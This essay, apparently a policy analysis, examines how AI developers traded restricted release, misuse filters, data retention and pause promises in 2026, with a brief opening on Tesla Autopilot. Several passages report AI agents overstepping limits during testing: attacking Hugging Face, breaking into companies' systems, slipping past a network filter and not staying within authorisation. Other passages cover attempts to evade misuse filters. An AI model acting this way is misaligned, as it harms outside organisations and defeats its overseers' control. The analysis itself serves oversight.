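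Pressure from investors is easier to document, though only recently. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that Tesla's sales were dropping and that the company was trying to convince investors that its future lay in making its self-driving software ubiquitous. Restricting that software would undermine the plan. But pressure reported in 2026 cannot explain why Tesla resisted the NTSB's recommendation nearly nine years earlier, in 2017. Sales figures from before and after a carmaker added or removed a limit on which roads its system works on would be better evidence, particularly if its competitors made no changes at the same time.

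Tesla's plans also leave less room to replace road limits with driver monitoring. In March 2026 it was preparing to produce the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and to run taxis with nobody behind the wheel in several US cities. A warning is useless when nobody can take over the driving, so Tesla will have to make the software safe enough without a driver or restrict where and when those cars operate.

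## Advanced AI models: limited release and misuse filters

Tesla resisted limits on where Autopilot works, but the developers of the most advanced AI models have repeatedly limited who may use them. The alternative to limiting access is a misuse filter, such as the classifiers on Fable 5.

Through vetting, a developer learns who a customer is, but little about what that customer will ask for later. A classifier can check each later request, but usually without information about who sent it or why. This matters most in cybersecurity, because a bank testing its own defences and a criminal planning to rob it may send very similar requests. A filter strict enough to block the criminal also blocks the bank, unless the developer has another way of recognising the bank.

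### From 50 partners to the general public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

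Others suspected additional motives. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argued that a shortage of computing power probably also shaped the decision. Three days earlier, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and its chatbot's website had been suffering outages. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether calling a model "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise it as the most powerful.

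On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later it made Fable 5 generally available and wrote that its safeguards were "now robust enough".

These two statements are hard to reconcile. The first called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's filters were deliberately imprecise, so Anthropic may have decided that strong safeguards were enough to launch. It is also possible that the last tests finished that week, or that Anthropic lowered its standard in order to launch. The announcements are compatible with all three explanations.

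### How often the filters act

Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average and told users when it did. In all other sessions, it performed effectively as well as the restricted Mythos 5. The filters therefore took away little of what most customers were paying for. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 scored four points higher than every other model on a widely used index of AI performance, even with the fallback switched on.

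Users vary widely around this average. Somebody building a shop's website might never trigger a fallback, while a biologist would have triggered one constantly at launch, and security staff had similar trouble. Anthropic loosened the filters twice in the following months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) report.

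| Release | Change in biology fallbacks | Change in cybersecurity fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | −85% | About −60% for some users |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | About −40% | About −60% |

If each figure is relative to the previous version, biology fallbacks were about 91% less common in November than in June, and cybersecurity fallbacks were up to 84% less common. All of these are the company's own figures.

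Anthropic said in November that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That is possible even if the newer filter flags far fewer sessions, because most of the sessions a filter flags are probably harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions involve real misuse, and a filter flags 50,000 sessions, including 990 of those 1,000. Then 49,010 of the flagged sessions, or 98%, are false alarms. The developer could cut flagged sessions by 55%, to 22,500, and still catch the same 990.

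But the number of blocks would be almost the same if the change had made the filter much worse. If the new filter caught only 890 of the 1,000 cases, it would flag 22,400 sessions instead of 22,500, while successful misuse would rise from 10 cases to 110. In September Anthropic announced that it had "improved" its safeguards, which, according to Axios, meant that users would trigger them less often. That is an improvement for customers, but it isn't evidence that safety got better or worse.

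A filter's protection also depends on the fallback model, because flagged users still get an answer. Fable 5.2 sends flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, and continues to send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Biologists lose less when the filter flags them by mistake, but a malicious user who is correctly flagged may also get a better answer.

### Whether the filters replaced the restriction

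In April Anthropic made wider release conditional on better safeguards, and according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly. Anthropic therefore stated its conditions for replacing limited release with safeguards two months before doing so, which is good evidence of substitution. The original restriction was Anthropic's own policy, so the company could change it without anyone's permission.

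The main rival explanation is computing capacity. If Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because it could not serve many customers, extra capacity rather than better filters may have made the June release possible. Although Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rationed it. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June, and then had to buy credits until capacity improved.

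Capacity may therefore have affected the release date. But it can't explain why the public got Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5, because the two are the same underlying model and Anthropic charged the same price for both. They differ in their filters, so concern about misuse must explain at least who got which version.

Before June, unvetted users couldn't use the model at all. Filters then replaced vetting for ordinary work, such as writing software or analysing documents. Users still need vetting for most dangerous work, and the filters determine which requests require it. The list of restricted topics has since become shorter.

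Vetting has also become less exclusive. Anthropic selected Project Glasswing's partners, but by November security teams and life scientists could apply through standing verification programmes. The security programme also covers less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose filters would otherwise block advanced cyber work. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they fix them. This limits what customers can do with the model instead of vetting them, and may suit defenders who would never pass or apply for full vetting.

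### Data retention

In June Anthropic made a smaller, less noticed substitution when it announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. Investigators need past traffic to detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. This was a serious drawback for business customers with confidential data, because many had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their traffic.

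In September Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alternative to having Anthropic store customers' prompts and responses. The data stays in the customer's own systems, and software monitors it automatically. By November it was in private testing with customers including Stripe and Salesforce. Meanwhile, eligible customers could keep using the models with no data retention, according to Help Net Security.

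Anthropic's public commitment made the 30-day rule a mandated control, and the new monitoring is the alternative measure. For eligible customers, however, the rule lapsed before the monitoring was in place. The extra risk may be small. For Mythos 5.2, the exemption covers customers who had already passed vetting for cyber work, so vetting still gives some protection. But the exemption leaves Anthropic less able to notice if an intruder takes over one of their accounts.

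### Restrictions from Washington

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Fable 5 came back later.

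Officials allowed Mythos 5 back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer filters and is therefore more dangerous, but only for a small group of known users. They seem to have trusted vetting more than filters. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about the general public.

Many security experts thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he is right, the order prevented little misuse, since attackers could use those other models. It also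 deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for two weeks. The order may not have been purely a judgement about safety, because relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk, and Anthropic had sued.

On the day Mythos 5 came back, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. The government had requested the limit under a new, unfinished framework in which developers voluntarily let it examine models for up to 30 days before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers.

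OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's threshold for cyber risk but could pose unforeseen dangers, especially if people combined it with other tools. The company therefore paired stronger safeguards with a phased release. Used this way, the two measures complement each other, because starting with a small group of users lets a developer find weaknesses in a filter before millions of people can exploit them.

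A limit that covers several companies also changes the competitive pressure on each. For two weeks, only Anthropic had to turn customers away, and OpenAI could have gained from that. Once the US government had restricted both companies' newest models, neither could easily profit from the other's restrictions, although the limits did not apply to developers in China.

### Astra, Argon and the November hold

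OpenAI set two levels of access to its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, without waiting for a government list of customers. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Axios had described a similar policy in June, under which OpenAI gave only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models.

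Google was more cautious at first. On 30 September it said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four advanced Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but it is unclear whether Argon was one of them.

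In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause is separate from a delay in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two, but some other reports treated them as one.

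| Model | Start of limit | Who decided | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 partners, later about 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | US government, by order | Nobody; from 26 June, some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 approved customers |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber capabilities | 3 September | OpenAI | A small group of testers |
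| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Google | Not the general public |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | Not the general public |

The November hold strengthens the case that Anthropic treats filters and restrictions as substitutes. It relaxed a restriction in June because it judged its filters good enough, then restricted access in the autumn because it judged them inadequate. If Anthropic had simply been abandoning restrictions as its rivals caught up, it would have had no reason to go back to one.

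Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November, three weeks before the disclosure. Either the hold began after that release or it applied only to models more capable than Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a November report by the evaluation group METR covered a newer internal Anthropic model, fairly close to Mythos 5.2 in ability. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic was holding back that model or another.

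### What waiting costs

In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. The Russian technology site iXBT also reports, in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), that he said Anthropic had planned to release the model in February and spent the extra four months on safeguards. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So a four-month wait could use up a typical lead.

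Amodei had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice, and outsiders can't verify the February date. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale to the public, is better evidence because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Anthropic warned in the prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But prospectuses list almost every conceivable risk, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognised these drawbacks without showing how large it expected them to be.

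Filters cost a company less than restricting release. In January Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). The same article gives the company's gross margin as 40%, so the direct costs of its service took 60% of its revenue. Even if all of that went on running models, a filter that added 5% would cost about 3% of revenue. A restriction gives up all the revenue from customers who fail vetting or never apply. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more topics than the earlier ones and may cost more, but they would have to cost many times as much before vetting became cheaper.

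There is also some evidence that competition affected the timing of releases. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, said of the launch that "part of it is competitive, plain and simple", though he was speaking as an outsider. Fable 5.1 went on sale two days before the first customers got GPT-6 Astra, and one investor called releasing it first "quite a flex". Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that every new capability could help justify a listing.

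Customer pressure is easier to connect to a specific change. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its filters kept intervening. The September update made the filters intervene less often. But Anthropic had said at launch that it would reduce false alarms over time, and it would have wanted to do so even without rivals, because blocking harmless work makes the product less useful. The complaints may have sped up a change Anthropic already planned to make.

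The November hold is evidence against the simplest account, that competition always overrides safety. Anthropic disclosed it 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to satisfy and Google had just released another model. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose 15.9% that day, although the index provider MSCI was also adding them to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy. Tech Trenches objects that every product that mattered for sales had come out on schedule. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

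Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also raise standards. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's and Google's restricted releases after Mythos Preview are consistent with this theory, but they could also be explained by the models having become more dangerous or by scrutiny from the US government.

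### Tests of the filters

The published test results for Fable 5 are good, but most of them come from Anthropic. In one set of cyber tasks, the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress. This shows that the filters recognise ordinary dangerous requests, but nobody in the test was trying to evade them. Anthropic also blocked flagged requests outright in the test, whereas customers' flagged requests are passed to Opus 4.8.

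An outside partner tried to evade the filters with 30 publicly known techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests, and the partner rated the cyber safeguards the most robust it had tested. The partner used single requests, whereas a determined attacker would keep trying. The earlier bug bounty and the UK AI Security Institute's brief attempt are closer to what such an attacker would do, and the institute's progress suggests that persistence can help. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every general method of getting past the filters. It aims to make such methods slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them widely, so the filters depend on the monitoring that data retention makes possible.

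Even if a filter stops every one of *n* independent test attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, a filter that blocks all of 100 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 3%. To show that a filter stops at least 99.9% of attempts, the break-even figure in the earlier example of a wide release, testers would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them blocked. Those attempts would also have to resemble what real attackers do.

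Misuse filters must become more robust as models improve. If a new model doubles the damage from each successful misuse, its filter must let through half as many attempts to keep total harm the same. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the known software flaws in Anthropic's test, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, so Fable 5.2's filters protect against a somewhat more capable model. Mediasat points out that on the company's other cyber tests, Mythos 5.2 is only about level with Opus 5.5.

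Anthropic's reason for the November hold follows the same logic, since the classifiers failed to meet a standard set for more capable models. This is the most informative judgement about the filters so far, because the company had a commercial reason to conclude that they met the standard. It has not said how far short they fell.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second threshold for biological weapons risk, which gives some support to loosening the biology filters. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

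Vetting has had less formal testing, and it has already failed at least once. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #165* that members of an online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. Tech Trenches says this happened on the day Anthropic announced the model. If outsiders can get around a restriction, a filter that replaces it can be less effective and still protect as well, but one intrusion doesn't show how many outsiders got in or what they did.

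### Misuse and total harm

No available figure comes close to measuring the total harm from restricted or filtered AI models. On 10 September Anthropic published a report on people who had misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations. In another, attackers tracked 42 European targets and breached 14, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026). Anthropic described these as its most notable cases, not a representative sample.

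The report can't show whether the June change increased misuse. It includes only cases that Anthropic discovered, and it covers all Claude models, many of which were on general sale long before Fable 5. A rise in detected cases could mean more misuse or better detection. For a fair comparison, somebody other than the developer would need to provide the number of misuse attempts and successes per user for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

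Some harm may also have moved to other products. Attackers used the coding agent Cursor to break into seven companies in August, according to Mediasat, though nothing indicates that Claude's filters drove them there. Wide release also makes it easier to copy a model by training another on its answers, because it exposes far more answers than a vetted release does. According to iXBT, Amodei worries most that such a copy would have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic claims that the methods it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%.

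Any benefits to defenders must be weighed against the risk of misuse. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Boehm argued that a tool limited to 200 organisations barely helps the industry, and that wide release would let all defenders work as fast as attackers. But Fable 5 sends cybersecurity requests to the weaker model, so its release helped defenders much less than he suggested. They gained more from later changes, such as wider verification and the use of Mythos 5.2 in Claude Security. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

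Competitors affect how long the choice between vetting and filtering matters. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If anybody can download such a model and run it privately, neither measure stops a determined attacker, and the choice between them makes almost no difference to misuse. However, flaws that defenders have already fixed stay fixed, so a delay does lasting good only to the extent that defenders use it to repair software. It is unknown whether they repaired more under the April restriction than they would have with an earlier, filtered release.

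Neither measure covers the harm that models do before they reach any customer. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during its own cybersecurity tests, and agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Vetting customers or filtering their requests would not have prevented these incidents. A developer that keeps a powerful model from the public but still uses it internally runs the same risk, so Anthropic's limit on its own employees' access may matter as much as the hold on sales.

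## AI companies: promises to pause and what replaced them

Vetting customers and filtering their requests don't make a model safer while its developer is still building and testing it. For that stage, several AI companies have relied on a promise to pause. A *company safety policy* names levels of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches each level. Some policies add that the company will pause if the safeguards aren't ready. A haulier making the same kind of promise would publicly commit to keeping its lorries in the yard whenever it had no reliable way of keeping drivers awake.

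A promise to pause is a mandated control, but it depends mainly on the company keeping its word. Anthropic has rewritten its promise several times.

### Anthropic's exceptions

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how the exceptions to this promise grew in later versions. The February 2026 wording comes from Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

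| Version | When Anthropic could relax its safeguards or decline to pause |
|---|---|
| 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| October 2024, kept in May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| Version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |

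The 2024 exception applied only if the rival was careless, so a close competitor that was equally careful would not have released Anthropic from its promise. In the sentence Axios quotes from version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a close competitor is enough to end the promise. This resembles the race models in which a leading team cuts safety once it knows a rival is near.

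Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is "significant", and unless it puts a number on the word, outsiders can't tell how large a lead it means. Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise will seldom apply if a significant lead has to be longer than that. If a few months is enough, the promise probably applied in spring 2026, when he says Anthropic was several months ahead.

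Version 3.0 also introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the safety improvements Anthropic intends to make, and a Risk Report assesses the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Because Anthropic weakened the pause promise and introduced these documents in the same rewrite, the change looks like substitution. But a report cannot stop a dangerous model by itself, though it could help if customers or regulators acted on it.

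Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports often reveal information that is embarrassing to the companies or alarming, though he worries that a less willing company could easily game them. Risk reports and pause promises also complement each other, since a frank report gives people grounds to demand the promised pause. Anthropic increased disclosure but reduced what it must do when it discloses bad news, so it partly replaced its pause promise and partly dropped it.

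Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Even some supporters of a pause accept this. According to Fudan University's summary of a report that proposes one, a single laboratory would achieve much less by stopping than several would together, because it would fall behind while its competitors carried on.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Axios that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. He argued that competition might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is a strong criticism of what companies did before 2026, but it doesn't address what a company should do once the race is under way and no law exists.

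During the same period, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, which fits Anthropic's argument about stopping alone. But Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so the refusal may also have won Anthropic customers.

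### Rival clauses at other companies

Anthropic is one of several developers whose safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer has a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a provision allowing weaker security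 for a model if less secure models that are at least as capable are already available. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that people can already get, which may include rivals' models.

The reasoning holds for an attacker who can switch to a similar model without safeguards, but not for accidents, such as harmful health advice, because these increase with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms ten of every million users a year without a certain safeguard and one with it. If a company with 9 million users has the safeguard and a rival with 1 million doesn't, the two products seriously harm 19 people a year. If the larger company drops the safeguard, the total rises to 100, even though its product is no worse than the one its rival already sells.

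A company that wants to use such a clause must also establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Both are hard to know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold, and developers keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a rival's model, or overlooks some of the rival's safeguards, will relax its own safeguards without good reason.

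Williams and colleagues warn that standards could fall suddenly, if one careless release triggers several companies' clauses at once, or gradually, in steps too small for anyone to notice. If six companies in turn each accepted 5% more risk than the one before, two rounds would raise accepted risk by 80%. If OpenAI keeps its promise to stay more protective than the other developer, it cannot become the least careful company, but its standards can still fall towards that company's level. Williams and colleagues also note that the practice would seem odd in aviation, where no company could expect its regulator to let it relax safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

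### How firm the policies were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%.

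Those industries have had decades to develop their rules, so low marks for AI companies were expected. The scores also measure what companies write rather than what they do. The wording of the policies is more informative than the scores. For significant steps such as pausing development, most policies use phrases like "may consider" and don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Two months after the study appeared, the company with the highest score weakened its pause promise, so a good score was little indication of how long a commitment would last.

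California's SB-53 law gives the policies some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety policy and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

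Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that companies will submit one document to satisfy the law and use another "for real". If the law covers only the compliance document, there is no fine for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The pauses of 2026

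OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026, even though developers' promises to pause had become weaker. This suggests that something besides those promises also restrained them.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The company then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback. The two-week pause covered training aimed at deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

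On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

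Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

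In a further experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Researchers may use the model for safety and security work during that time. A company interested only in speed would avoid both this wait and the November hold on general release.

None of these measures followed from a published promise that obliged Anthropic to act. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says the company "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and delayed training because it did not yet meet that standard. Alignment here means making a model behave as its developers intend. Anthropic chose the standard and the delay at about the same time, and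 can revise both. Amodei calls the measures first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

Making a promise in advance lets managers set the standard before they know what they will have to give up to meet it. Employees can then point to that standard when a rival is about to release something. Anthropic's old policy seems to have worked this way in 2025, when the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for them.

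A company that decides case by case whether to pause can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies barely mention how a company would look for unknown risks, and that they offer little more than research plans for dealing with loss of control. A developer that paused only when its policy required a pause might not have done so after the Hugging Face attack.

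Anthropic's position also became less conditional during the year. According to Tech Trenches, its slowdown pledge in June applied only if every rival did the same. Mowshowitz read the October share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but take other steps only with the rest of the industry. By the end of November, it had announced both the delay and the 14-day wait unilaterally.

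Money and control may explain why Anthropic could afford a delay. It had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't simply vote a delay down. But TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* puts its commitments to rent chips and servers at no less than $417 billion. Anthropic must pay this however well its models sell, so a long pause would be much harder to afford than a short one.

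Amodei has proposed a law that would make such pauses binding. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and officials could block the training or release of models without matching safeguards. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers such blocks to a cap on computing power because they reward companies for developing safer technology.

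But Tech Trenches points to a narrower draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The essay may reflect a change of mind in the following six weeks, or the company may ask for more in public than in private. A bill with the essay's terms and Anthropic's open support would settle which explanation is right.

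### The delay in the October prospectus

Anthropic had partly disclosed Amodei's delay before he announced it. Its share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October, five weeks before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors in the section on risks that it had put off the first stage of training for a new model by "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the same passage, as does EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), published on the day trading began.

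These accounts differ slightly from the essay. Hindustan Times wrote that Anthropic had "paused training", but by Amodei's dates the training was not due to start until November, so in October the company was describing a postponement. The accounts of the prospectus give no starting month and mention only theft as a reason, whereas Amodei also cited alignment. The two delays are almost certainly the same one, judging by their length and purpose.

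Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay for the essay, because it had disclosed the delay earlier and misleading investors carries legal risk. The disclosure also adds to the evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic delayed despite warning in the same document that safety measures could weaken its position against competitors.

### What outsiders can check

The 2026 measures vary a good deal in how far anybody outside the companies can confirm them.

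| Measure | Outside evidence | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Statement in a share prospectus | The original start date and the standard for resuming |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None so far | Which research uses the new model |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Named organisations, one of which has published findings | What the company does not show them |
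| OpenAI's training pauses | The company's own reports | Which runs stopped, and for how long |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not go on sale | How employees use it |

The 14-day wait is the hardest to check because Anthropic decides which research makes models safer and which makes them more capable, and much research does both. Tech Trenches objects that nobody appears to audit the wait or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

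Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. OpenAI has also committed to using embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees most of a company's work can catch careless mistakes but can't rule out a problem in the rest.

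METR's review of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. WPXI reports that they estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Still, the finding suggests that the evaluators had some independence, since a company trying to look cautious would be unlikely to choose it.

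The estimate also helps in judging how useful the delays are. Suppose an advance that took six months a year ago now takes three. Safety staff who work no faster than before have three fewer months to prepare for it, and a six-week delay restores about half of the lost time.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic much less. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, losing all of that help for 14 days would set research back by less than six days. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The main benefit is that people get two weeks to study a new model before it helps develop the next one.

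### Models that reached outside systems

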